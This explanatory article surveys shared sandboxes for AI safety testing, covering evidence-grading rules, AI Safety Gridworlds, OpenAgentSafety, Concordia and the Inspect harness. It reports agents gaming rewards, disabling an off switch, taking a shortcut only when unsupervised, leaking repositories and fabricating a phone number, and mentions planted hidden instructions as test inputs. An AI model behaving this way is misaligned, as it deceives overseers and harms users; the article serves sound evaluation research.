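# Collaborative sandboxes for AI safety research: models, purposes and precedents

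## What a shared sandbox is and what can be shared

A sandbox is a bounded, monitored environment in which an AI system can act without affecting anything outside it. A shared, or collaborative, sandbox is one that more than one organisation uses, in whole or in part. The organisations may share the code, the computers, the model under test, the test procedure or only the results. Government institutes, universities, AI developers and private suppliers run shared sandboxes, mostly to learn how AI systems fail before a failure harms anybody.

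### Why researchers test AI systems in bounded environments

If a language model only answers questions, a researcher can judge it by reading its answers. It is harder to judge an agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. Whether an agent deletes the wrong files or obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page may depend on its own earlier steps, so the researcher has to let it run. On a company's real systems, it could delete files the company needs. Real systems also change between runs, so the researcher can't repeat an experiment exactly. A sandbox contains the damage and lets the researcher reset everything and start again.

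The drawback is that sandbox tests provide evidence about behavior in the sandbox, not in the world. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a hypothetical case from robotics in which a learned controller passes a large suite of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulated gripper is too ideal and the simulated clock has no jitter, so the tests cannot reveal the fault. The tests also leave out the one object whose appearance sets off a sabotaged controller. Running the same suite more times would not reveal any of these problems.

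### Where the word comes from

The term "sandbox" began in computer security, with a narrower meaning. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, wanted to protect large programs from add-on modules that other people wrote. The POSTGRES database, for example, accepted outside code for new data types, and a bug in that code could corrupt the whole database. One remedy was to give each module its own address space, a region of memory that the hardware keeps separate, but a call between address spaces often took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary call.

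Wahbe and colleagues kept everything in one address space and rewrote the untrusted module's machine code instead. Before each instruction that might write or jump to a forbidden address, they inserted two others. The first clears the top bits of the target address, and the second sets them to the pattern that marks the module's own segment of memory. A stray write therefore lands in the module's own memory. They called this sandboxing, and it increased the running time of their test programs by about 4% on average.

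Their sandboxing method gained speed by giving the developer no information about where a fault lay. They also described a slower variant that checks each address and halts on a bad one, which lets the developer find the offending instruction. AI researchers cannot give up diagnosis for speed, because they use the sandbox to study failures.

Three years later, *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) credited the term to Wahbe's group and extended it to whole programs. Web browsers of the time passed downloaded files to helper programs, such as document viewers, which were large, buggy and open to malicious input. The paper's tool, Janus, checked every request a helper made to the operating system and refused any that no rule explicitly allowed. The helper could otherwise run freely. This is much closer to how people now confine an AI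 agent, which can act freely inside the sandbox but has only a short list of permitted ways to reach outside it.

Security trainers built a larger environment called a cyber range. *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own traffic, web pages and email. People can legally practise attack and defence there, and firms can test products. Some ranges include real hardware, and some can connect to other ranges.

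In finance, the word "sandbox" took on a legal sense. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, proposed a "regulatory sandbox" to the Treasury in November 2015. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes a "safe space" where firms can try new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The legal tools would be restricted licences, waivers of particular rules, and letters promising no enforcement action over the test. Firms would test their products on real customers. In one example, a firm offers automated investment advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers review each piece of advice before any transaction goes through. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, on the first year, also describes tests in a live market with safeguards.

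So a regulatory sandbox, including the kind that the European Union now requires for AI, need not involve any technical containment. The FCA also proposed a "virtual sandbox" that industry would lead, where firms would test away from the market on public data or on data from other firms. This would be a shared sandbox in the ordinary sense.

### The definition and its eight parts

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe try to cover these uses with one definition. They define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The environment may be simulated, emulated, virtualised or a supervised part of the real world. Their definition is wider than the technical one because it includes field trials, but it is also stricter because it excludes environments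 that have no real boundary or leave no usable record.

They write the sandbox as a list of eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Suppose a company wants an agent to process its employees' expense claims. The agent would read claims on an internal website, pay or refuse them, and email the claimants. The company builds a copy of the website and tests the agent there. The eight parts might look like this.

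| Part | What it stands for | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The system under test | One fixed version of the language model, with the tools and instructions that the company plans to give it |
| E | The environment model | The copied website, with invented employees, invented claims and a mail server that delivers nowhere |
| B | The boundary | A virtual machine with no route to the internet, and a login that works only on the copy |
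| C | The inputs and disturbances that testers can control | The claims themselves, a server error halfway through a task, a hidden instruction planted in a scanned receipt |
| M | The measuring layer | A log of every page and tool call, and a comparison of the database before and after |
| I | The means of intervention | A stop button, a limit on steps, a human check on large payments |
| A | The preserved evidence | Full transcripts, the model version, a snapshot of the website and the scoring script |
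| R | The residual risk | Unknown holes in the virtual machine, attacks nobody tried, quirks of the real payment system that the copy lacks |

C covers everything the testers could vary, which is always more than they did vary, so Singh and colleagues use a separate symbol for the cases actually run. They also distinguish the apparatus from its record. Without that record, even a sandbox that worked perfectly may support few conclusions. For example, if the company discards its snapshot of the website and a colleague gets a different result next month, she cannot tell whether the agent or the site changed.

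Say the agent handles 500 claims and pays none that it should have refused. On the scheme of Singh and colleagues, the company may conclude that this agent, in this sandbox, with these interventions and this way of measuring, behaved properly over those 500 cases, give or take a stated uncertainty. "It is safe to connect the agent to the real payment system" is a different claim, and getting there takes six kinds of assumption:

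- fidelity: the copy behaves like the real site in the respects that matter
- coverage: the 500 claims resemble what staff, and fraudsters, will really submit
- observability: the logs would have shown a wrong payment or a leaked document
- containment: the controls limited the harm that the agent could do during the test
- transfer: there is some reason to expect the same behaviour on the real site
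- governance: somebody has the authority to review the record, and the review enters the decision

Transfer is probably the hardest of these to achieve with a language model. An agent may recognise from the invented employees that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real work, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

### What neighbouring kinds of test can establish

People use "sandbox" loosely for several other things, which Singh and colleagues distinguish by the evidence each one provides. Their list also includes digital twins and hardware rigs, which matter mainly for robots and industrial equipment.

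| Kind of test environment | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks, data and scoring | A comparable measurement of one narrow property | Safety in deployment, or any behaviour outside the protocol |
| Simulator: a synthetic world in which a system runs | How the system behaves when its actions have consequences, at low risk and with repeatable variations | That the real world works the same way, without calibration and evidence of transfer |
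| Testbed: configured infrastructure for a class of systems | Repeatable results under stated assumptions about the set-up | Anything general beyond that hardware, software and workload |
| Cyber range: a contained network for attack and defence | How an attack unfolds and how defenders respond | Physical safety or readiness for deployment, unless the range models the consequences of an attack |
| Regulatory sandbox: a supervised legal arrangement | That a supervised trial took place, and what the regulator learned from it | That the product works, is safe, or complies with the law beyond what the evidence covers |
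| AI sandbox, as Singh and colleagues define it | Results that a reader can interpret, because they come with their boundary, evidence and assumptions | Anything about conditions that the testers did not model, measure, contain and audit |

The last row makes AI sandboxes look slightly better than they are. Singh and colleagues include good record-keeping in their definition, but many real environments called AI sandboxes lack it.

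The categories also overlap, so one piece of software can belong to several. The copied office website is a benchmark when it has a hundred fixed tasks and one scoring script. If the company keeps the servers configured so that any new office agent can connect, it has a testbed. If it adds a mail server, a few workstations and a person playing the attacker, the testbed starts to become a cyber range. If a data-protection authority then agrees to supervise a trial with real staff, the company has entered a regulatory sandbox with the same software. Each use supports a different conclusion. Singh and colleagues warn in particular against treating admission to a regulatory sandbox as technical validation. A supervisor's approval is evidence about the process, so claims about the product need separate evidence.

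### A claim is as strong as its weakest necessary evidence

A sandbox can give good evidence on some points and poor evidence on others. Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions of evidence, including observability, reproducibility, containment, timing, attack and fault injection, and transfer from sandbox to field, and grade each one against a stated claim. Strong means that there are documented measurements a reviewer can inspect. Moderate means that the capability is documented and plausible but not fully validated. Weak means that the evidence is partial or indirect, and Absent means that the needed evidence does not exist. Unclear means that there is too little public information to tell, and it counts as Absent when somebody wants to rely on the claim.

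The rule for combining the grades is to take the lowest:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions on which a failure would by itself defeat the argument for D, and e(d) is the grade on dimension d. L(D) is the most that the evidence can support. On this view, averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a high grade on one dimension, such as excellent logs, does not make up for a failure on another, such as a missing lock.

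One of the four worked examples is a tool-using agent. The sandbox combines WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, with ToolSandbox, in which tools keep their state from one call to the next. A high rate of completed tasks in this sandbox does not show that the agent can safely use tools on real accounts. Observability and reproducibility are both Strong, because the sandbox has a versioned task suite and complete records of every run. But adversarial testing is Weak, because the tests leave out hidden instructions in the content the agent reads. The evidence that consequences carry over to real use is also Weak, because the tests leave out actions that nobody can undo. Containment is Absent, because there is no evidence that permission controls would restrain an agent with authority over a real account.

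L(D) = min(Strong, Strong, Weak, Weak, Absent) = Absent

Even if the agent completes every task, the answer stays the same. Running ten times as many tasks or adding an excellent suite of hidden instructions would not change it either, because containment would still be the lowest-rated dimension. Strong evidence on containment alone would raise the cap only to Weak, where two dimensions are tied, and both must improve before the cap rises again. The rule's practical value seems to be in helping testers identify the next experiment worth paying for.

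The alternative is to make a narrower claim, such as "The agent completes these tasks with the tool permissions it had in the sandbox." This claim does not cover real accounts, so the evidence on real-account containment is no longer needed, and the records support the claim. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension merely because its grade is inconvenient, so the claim itself has to be narrowed.

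A safeguard around the agent also affects what a safety claim depends on. If the expenses company has a human approve every payment, its claim depends less on the agent's judgement and more on the approval step. To rely on that step, the company has to show that the approver sees the right information in time and can actually stop the payment.

The rule has limits, most of which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It gives no probability that a system is safe, and a row of Strong grades does not prove that the evidence is sufficient taken together. A grade of Absent means that nobody has shown the agent to be safe on real accounts, which is different from showing it to be dangerous. Taking the minimum also loses information, because a test with one missing piece gets the same mark as a test with nothing, so Singh and colleagues keep the full set of grades next to the cap. The weakest part of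 the rule is probably the choice of which dimensions are necessary. Standards settle some of this in fields such as road vehicles and industrial control. Elsewhere it is a matter of judgement, and whoever wants the claim to pass has a motive to judge generously. The three researchers assigned the grades in the example themselves, for a configuration they specified, and ran no new experiments to do so.

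### What organisations can share

The items below are ordered roughly from those anyone can copy to those available only under a contract. This ordering is the author's own and does not come from a published taxonomy.

- Code. Anyone can download the environment and run a private copy. Inspect, a government institute's open-source evaluation framework, is of this kind. Nobody needs permission, but each user has to find a model to test, and copies drift apart as people change settings.
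- A hosted model. One organisation runs a model on its own machines and many researchers send experiments to it. This helps people who could never afford the hardware, and it means that they all study the same model.
- A protocol. Each participant tests on its own machines but follows the same tasks, procedure and scoring. Data and models can stay at home. The difficulty is to make sure that the participants really did the same thing.
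- Access to a developer's models. A company lets outsiders test a system that they could not otherwise reach, sometimes before release or with its safeguards (the filters and monitoring around a deployed model) switched off. The company decides how deep the access goes.
- Supervision. A public authority oversees trials by several firms and learns from all of them. The firms share the authority's guidance and attention, and perhaps no software whatever.
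- A supplier's environment. A specialist firm builds a test network and several developers use it under contract. The developers get realistic tests without building them, and outsiders may see very little of how the tests work.

Real arrangements often mix these. Joint tests of a developer's unreleased model, for example, need a protocol as well as access.

Sharing a sandbox brings risks that a private one does not have. Singh and colleagues treat other users of the same machines as a separate threat, because a compromised user might leak data through shared storage or processors, or contaminate someone else's results. They recommend dedicated hardware for sensitive runs and tests of the isolation between users. For arrangements in which each party keeps its data and models on its own systems, they want a demonstration that private information stays private and that the joint result agrees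 with the local records.

They also distinguish harm that escapes the sandbox from corruption of the evidence inside it. A tampered log or a poisoned test file can make a dangerous system look safe even if nothing crosses the sandbox's boundary. In a shared sandbox, one such fault can mislead every organisation that relies on the affected component.

### Why organisations share them

One purpose of a shared sandbox is to compare methods on equal terms. If two laboratories each report that their defence stops 90% of attacks, the figures are hard to compare unless both defences were tested against the same attacks, on the same model, with the same scoring. A shared environment removes at least the accidental differences in test conditions.

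Another use of a sandbox is to study dangerous behaviour without causing harm. Researchers who want to know whether an agent can break into a network, or will deceive its user, must give it a network to attack or a user to deceive. Good containment is expensive and easy to get wrong, so there is a case for building it well once and sharing it, although any mistake in it then affects everyone who uses it.

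Replication needs more than published code. Singh and colleagues note that online services, default settings and test files change over time, which can make a result impossible to repeat even if nobody has withdrawn anything. A shared environment with fixed versions slows this decay. It also lets a second team rerun the original experiment before trying a variation, to find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from the experimental setup.

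The most obvious reason to share a sandbox is cost. A university group may not be able to host a large model, and a small developer may not be able to build a convincing corporate network for its agent to attack. The FCA's virtual sandbox had a similar rationale, as it would have let firms test on data supplied by other firms.

The last purpose is independent checking. A developer that tests its own product picks the tests, keeps the logs and writes the summary. Singh and colleagues note that a report can mislead by omission even when every trace in it is authentic. An outside tester helps only if they have enough access to choose some of the tests and see the failures. Downloadable code doesn't provide that access if the model stays on the developer's servers.

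These purposes conflict. Replication is easier when every task is published, but developers can then tune their systems to the tasks, deliberately or not, and the comparison loses its value. Hiding the tasks protects the comparison but makes it harder for others to check. Singh and colleagues suggest private or rotating test sets together with independent retests, but they still list the conflict between reproducibility and secrecy among the remaining risks.

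## Published simulated worlds: AI Safety Gridworlds, OpenAgentSafety and Concordia

Some research groups give up secrecy and publish the whole sandbox, including its tasks, so that others can replicate their work. Published environments range from a grid of at most a hundred squares to an office with working software or a town whose simulated residents talk to each other.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

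In 2017, machine learning had large public datasets for image recognition and public suites of games for learning agents, but no comparable suite for safety. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out to provide one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their environments are for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent moves around a small grid one square at a time. It loses a point with every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal square, if there is one. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps.

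Each environment has two scoring functions. The reward function, R, provides the reward the agent learns from. The performance function, R*, measures what the designers actually want, and the agent never sees it. If R and R* are identical, Leike and colleagues call the environment a robustness problem. The agent has the right incentive but may still fail, for example because a lava lake has moved since training. If R and R* differ, they call it a specification problem, because the designers are rewarding the wrong thing. They thought specification problems deserved more attention, because an agent usually earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

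The boat race is a specification problem simple enough to work by hand. The agent steers a boat around a track and is supposed to keep going clockwise. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and pays the usual 1 point per step. R* is the amount of clockwise motion minus the amount of anticlockwise motion, counted here in steps. Assume that every second tile is an arrow tile. A boat that sails around for 100 steps enters 50 of them:

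R = (50 × 3) − 100 = 50, and R* = 100 − 0 = 100

Now take a boat that moves onto one arrow tile, backs off it and moves on again, for the same 100 steps. It also enters an arrow tile 50 times:

R = (50 × 3) − 100 = 50, and R* = 50 − 50 = 0

The agent gets exactly the same reward for racing and for dithering, so the total reward gives it no reason to prefer the race.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They used 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In four of the five specification environments, both algorithms earned high visible rewards but scored badly on R*. They moved back and forth in the boat race, pushed a box into a position from which they could not retrieve it, and took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away. In a garden where the reward depended on how many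 tomatoes looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered. In the fifth environment, which has a button that disables the agent's off switch, only A2C learned to press the button.

The agents did not do much better on robustness. When the researchers shifted the bridge over the lava by one square, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

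These results did not surprise the researchers, because neither algorithm had a way to infer what its designers meant. They also anticipated the objection that it is unfair to grade an agent on a score it cannot see. They replied that designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward, so we should want agents that follow its spirit. They argued that an algorithm that misbehaves on a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment. They did not claim that an algorithm that passes the tests is safe, and passing would not prove that it is.

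### Language models on the same grids

The grids are still in use, now with language models in place of the original algorithms. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models text versions of them. The prompt identified the agent's symbol and the available moves, but did not mention the goal or what earned a reward. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so by the arithmetic above a perfect boat race earns 25 visible points and 50 hidden ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, averaged 24 and 48, so it had worked out that it should go around. GPT-5-mini averaged 9 and 13. In one run it moved back and forth between two squares even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating.

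In the absent supervisor environment, an agent loses 30 points for crossing a tile on the shortest path, but only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score, R*, deducts the 30 points every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones. An agent that always crosses the tile would produce that gap of 15, and Çağatan and Zhao confirm that the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. They count the result as gaming the specification, but an agent that takes the penalty in half the episodes is not exploiting the supervisor's absence. More likely, it has not detected that the tile matters.

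They checked whether vague instructions explained the failures, but only in the boat race. Telling the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that the reasoning version reached without being told. They conclude that the prompt was not the main problem, but the instruction closed a little over half of the gap between the two versions.

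The training experiments provide stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between visible and hidden scores. After training, the two larger models earned about 22 visible points in the boat race, close to the maximum for pure dithering, and roughly 0 hidden ones. With the absent supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. An agent penalised in half its episodes could not average 40, so this model had probably learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, which is the behaviour the 2017 environment was designed to expose. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and two changes to the training method all failed to remove the problem.

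A good score can also be misleading. In the off-switch environment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B achieved a nearly perfect hidden score because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and inferred that it must have picked up the object.

Gridworlds also leave out nearly everything involved in an agent's practical work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) partly addresses this by pairing five gridworlds with five written scenarios, including a database migration and a software deployment, that contain the same hazards.

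### A simulated office

The easiest way to build a richer world is to have a language model invent it. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to play the user, invent the responses of the agent's tools and grade the result. They ran about 8,700 simulations with 12 models, across 132 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance, and found safety risks in 62% of cases. This approach lets researchers include tools that would be unsafe to use for real, such as a traffic control system. But an invented tool may not behave like a real one. Zhou and colleagues inspected 100 simulations and found a critical error in the tool's behaviour in 6% of them.

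OpenAgentSafety, first published in July 2025 by an overlapping team, replaces the invented tools with working ones. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, run each task as follows:

1. The researcher starts a Docker container, a package of software that runs in isolation from the host computer. It holds the files, the task description and a script that will check the outcome.
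2. Inside the container, the agent gets a command line, a file system, a Python interpreter and a web browser. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, connects these to the language model.
3. The browser opens local copies of three kinds of website: OwnCloud for sharing files, GitLab for storing code and Plane for tracking work. An agent that publishes a confidential document there really does publish it, but only on a site that nobody else can visit.
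4. A chat tool connects the agent to simulated colleagues and customers. Language models play these people, and some of them have goals that conflict with the user's.
5. When the agent stops, the researchers save the full transcript and score it in two ways.

The checking script examines only what has changed, and reports an unsafe outcome if, say, a protected file is gone or a private document has become public. Separately, GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and decides whether the agent behaved safely, completed an unsafe act, attempted one without completing it, or failed before it reached the dangerous part of the task. Using both methods makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, since the script cannot recognise a failed attempt at sabotage and the model may overlook a leaked password in a long transcript.

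Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to produce variations on them, and checked all 356 resulting tasks. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, from data loss to legal violations. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

The unsafe rates below include only the runs in which the agent reached the danger.

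| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Unsafe outcome found by the script | Runs that never reached the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

The headline result uses GPT-4.1's judgements, which rank Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the three safest models, but the scripts rank them as the two least safe. These two models left an unsafe result in about half of the runs that counted, compared with about a third for the other five. The weaker agents probably attempted unsafe actions but failed to complete them, which a script records as safe. The better ranking for choosing a model depends on whether the reader cares more about what a model tries to do or the damage it causes.

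Incompetence also hides risk when an agent fails before it meets the hazard. Between 35% and 49% of runs ended this way, often because the agent could not log in or download a file. Better agents will get further, and some will then do harm that earlier agents never got far enough to attempt.

Models were not much safer when users meant well. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with an openly malicious user, but in 86% of tasks where everyone had good intentions. Its training seems to have taught it to recognise harmful requests rather than harmful consequences. When asked to do an ordinary programming task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into the code. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 with well-meaning users but worse with malicious ones. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o for almost every combination of intentions.

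The real rates may be considerably higher. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs. Of the runs in which they thought the agent had reached the danger, they judged 90% unsafe, while the automatic judge, GPT-4.1, judged 45% unsafe. The automatic judge tended to miss cases where the agent agreed to a harmful request without saying so, such as by calling the tool that carried it out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, but these bounds apply only to the tasks they tested. The researchers built every task around a hazard, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves in an ordinary week. Developers have also since released models newer than the seven tested.

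### Worlds with many agents

OpenAgentSafety tests one agent at a time, surrounded by simulated people. Leike and colleagues had also left multi-agent problems out of AI Safety Gridworlds, because they found these problems hard to express on a grid. But agents that work for different people will increasingly meet, and a group of them may do harm that none of them would do alone.

Melting Pot, a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, tests them alongside partners they did not meet in training, in situations where the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Its successors keep the rules of the world, called the substrate, separate from the other players, called the background population, so a researcher can vary one and hold the other fixed.

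Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, supports simulations of this kind in ordinary language. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They borrowed Concordia's central idea from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, both the players and the game master are programs built around a language model.

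Suppose Alice has 15 coins and announces that she is buying Bob's bicycle for 20. The game master treats this as an attempt and looks up Alice's money, which the researcher has made a "grounded variable", a quantity the game master must track and check. She cannot afford the bicycle, so the game master tells her the action is invalid. If she and Bob agree on 10 coins instead, the game master writes a short statement of the event, updates both balances, moves the clock forward and tells each character what they could observe. If Bob has promised the bicycle to Carol in the same turn, the game master must also settle the conflict.

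The researcher chooses which variables to ground. Everything else depends on the language model's output staying consistent, so a simulation may keep perfect accounts and still lose track of who was in the room. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that there was no agreement on how to interpret language-model simulations of human groups. They thought the field's highest priority should be to find the conditions under which the results generalise.

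*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used Concordia at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The contest measured whether an agent could find and use opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners. The tasks in its five environments included haggling, agreeing on a pub, and organising collective action by workers.

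The organisers placed each agent in two kinds of group. When it was a visitor, it was in the minority among background players and had to notice and fit in with the local customs. When it was a resident, several copies of it formed the majority, and the organisers watched whether cooperation survived a minority of newcomers who might not cooperate. The score depended on how many members of the group ended up playing strategies the organisers had classed in advance as cooperative.

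Entrants supplied only the code around the language model, such as memory and planning routines, so nobody could win by paying for a better model. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on private ones. This is a reasonable compromise between publishing every scenario and hiding them all, though somebody has to run the private tests. The agents had moderate success at negotiation and did much worse where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

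A high score in such a contest does not show that agents are safe. Two sellers who quietly agree to keep their prices up are cooperating well, at their customers' expense. A market simulation can measure what those customers lose. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. They search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. Its invented customers and firms let researchers measure the economic gains from such a market and how far manipulation and bias distort it.

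### Five requirements, and the trade-off between scale and fidelity

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, sets out what the foundation wants from multi-agent environments. They should scale to a realistic number and variety of agents. They should have high fidelity, capturing how frontier agents behave rather than a coarse abstraction of that behavior. They should also be safe, reproducible and externally valid, meaning that researchers can state the conditions under which a result should and should not be trusted.

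Judged by their published descriptions, the environments meet these requirements unevenly.

| Requirement | AI Safety Gridworlds | OpenAgentSafety | Concordia | Magentic Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable | No, one learning agent on a small board | Partly, one agent and some simulated people | In principle, with many calls to a language model | Designed for markets with many buyers and sellers |
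| High-fidelity | Low | High for tools, lower for people | Good for conversation, weak for anything not grounded | Language-model agents, but invented customers and firms |
| Externally valid | No account of when results carry over | Realistic tools, but no measured link to real use | An open question, as its designers admit | Allows comparison across several simulated markets |
| Safe | Yes, trivially | Yes, through the container and local websites | Yes, unless the researcher connects real apps | Yes, since the transactions are simulated |
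| Reproducible | Almost exactly | The tasks are, the conversations less so | The rules are, the narration less so | Open code, with the same difficulty over conversations |

Scale and fidelity are hard to combine. Every agent in a population needs its own calls to a language model at every step, and in Concordia the game master needs additional calls. Realistic surroundings also take effort to build. Zhou and colleagues could compile 132 scenarios in seven fields because a model generated the tools, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that adding tasks also meant adding working websites, which is slow.

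The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using smaller models, trained to imitate frontier models, as cheaper substitutes. This might work well for studying common behaviour such as routine bargaining. It looks riskier for rare behaviour, because a small model could imitate a frontier model in almost every conversation and still fail to reproduce the one in ten thousand that the researcher is looking for. Researchers would have to check the small models against the frontier models on those rare cases, which again requires running the frontier models at scale.

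Experiments have also become harder to reproduce since the gridworlds, because OpenAgentSafety and HAICOSYSTEM use language models to play the other people and judge the results, and a company may update or withdraw those models.

### Whether the results hold outside

All four do worst on external validity, and some researchers think that better simulations will not fix this. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that scores from sandboxed benchmarks reflect accidents of the test environment as well as what an agent can do. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on. An agent with the right skills can also score too low because it gets stuck on a broken button or a CAPTCHA. As agents improve, evaluators also have to build more elaborate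 sandboxes to challenge them, and at some point it may be cheaper to test agents in real environments.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as an alternative. They identify these by their overall pattern on five dimensions: whether the evaluation takes place in a real setting with live services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether the evaluators rely on close reading of the logs. No single dimension is decisive, and some open-world evaluations run inside a sandbox.

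For their first trial, they asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost around $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. People had to step in five times, but the agent was at fault only once, when it lost track of its login details.

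The most interesting result for safety, found in the logs, was that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking. A script that checked whether the app had been published would have recorded a complete success. A sandbox designer is also unlikely to think of a phone number field as a hazard. The real world contains situations that nobody thought to simulate, which seems to be the best argument for testing agents there.

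Kapoor and colleagues concede that the realism of open-world evaluations has drawbacks: a handful of runs cannot rank models, nobody can repeat a run exactly, and changes to the internet make results from different years hard to compare. They also designed their trial to measure capability. They told the agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can, whatever it believes about the test. They recognise that this reasoning does not carry over to safety, because an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Taking an agent out of the sandbox doesn't remove this problem, known as evaluation awareness.

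Defenders of simulated worlds also reply that nobody can responsibly study dangerous group behaviour live. The Cooperative AI Foundation requires that researchers be able to study such behaviour without the risk of uncontrolled deployment. Even mild cases affect strangers. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A live experiment on whether agents will fix prices or pass malicious instructions to each other could harm many more people, none of whom agreed to take part.

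This reply is convincing about where to do the research, but it does not make the results more accurate. A simulated market may be the only acceptable place to study price-fixing and still be a bad guide to real markets. Simulations can show that a harmful pattern is possible, and researchers can use them to compare two safeguards under the same conditions. They are much worse at predicting how often the pattern will occur once agents are in general use.

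The argument that failing a simple test is a bad sign was fair for algorithms that learned everything they knew on the grid, but it needs some qualification for language models. A language model has a lot of other knowledge and may pass or fail because it misread a symbol. Researchers need to read the transcripts before drawing a conclusion from either result.

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants proposals for using data from real deployments to design environments and to check their validity. Researchers could start with harmless behaviour, for example by comparing a simulation's predictions of how agents haggle with records of real agents haggling. If the predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the simulation's results on price-fixing. Accurate predictions would justify some trust, although price-fixing may still depend on factors that don't arise in ordinary haggling.

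## Inspect: a government institute's open-source evaluation framework

Every simulated world in the previous section needs a harness, the software that gives a model tasks, carries out its tool calls and records the run. A research group may spend months writing one.

Inspect is a harness that anyone can download and use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote it for its own evaluations and released the code in spring 2024.

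### One task from prompt to score

An evaluation in Inspect has three basic parts. The dataset is a list of samples, each with a prompt and usually a correct answer. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. It may be a single question or an agent that takes many steps. The scorer grades the answer. If the agent has to run commands, the researcher also specifies a sandbox.

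UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle in which the player must find a secret string (the flag) hidden on a computer. A single sample runs as follows:

1. Inspect reads the sample, which holds the text of the puzzle, some files and the correct flag. It starts a new Docker container for this sample alone and copies the files into it.
2. The solver sends the model its instructions. The model learns what a flag looks like and that it has two tools, a Linux command line and Python.
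3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to list the files. This request is only text. Inspect reads it, runs the command in the container and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model reads the output and asks for another command. This continues until the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches 30 messages.
5. If the answer is wrong, the model may try again, up to three attempts in all.
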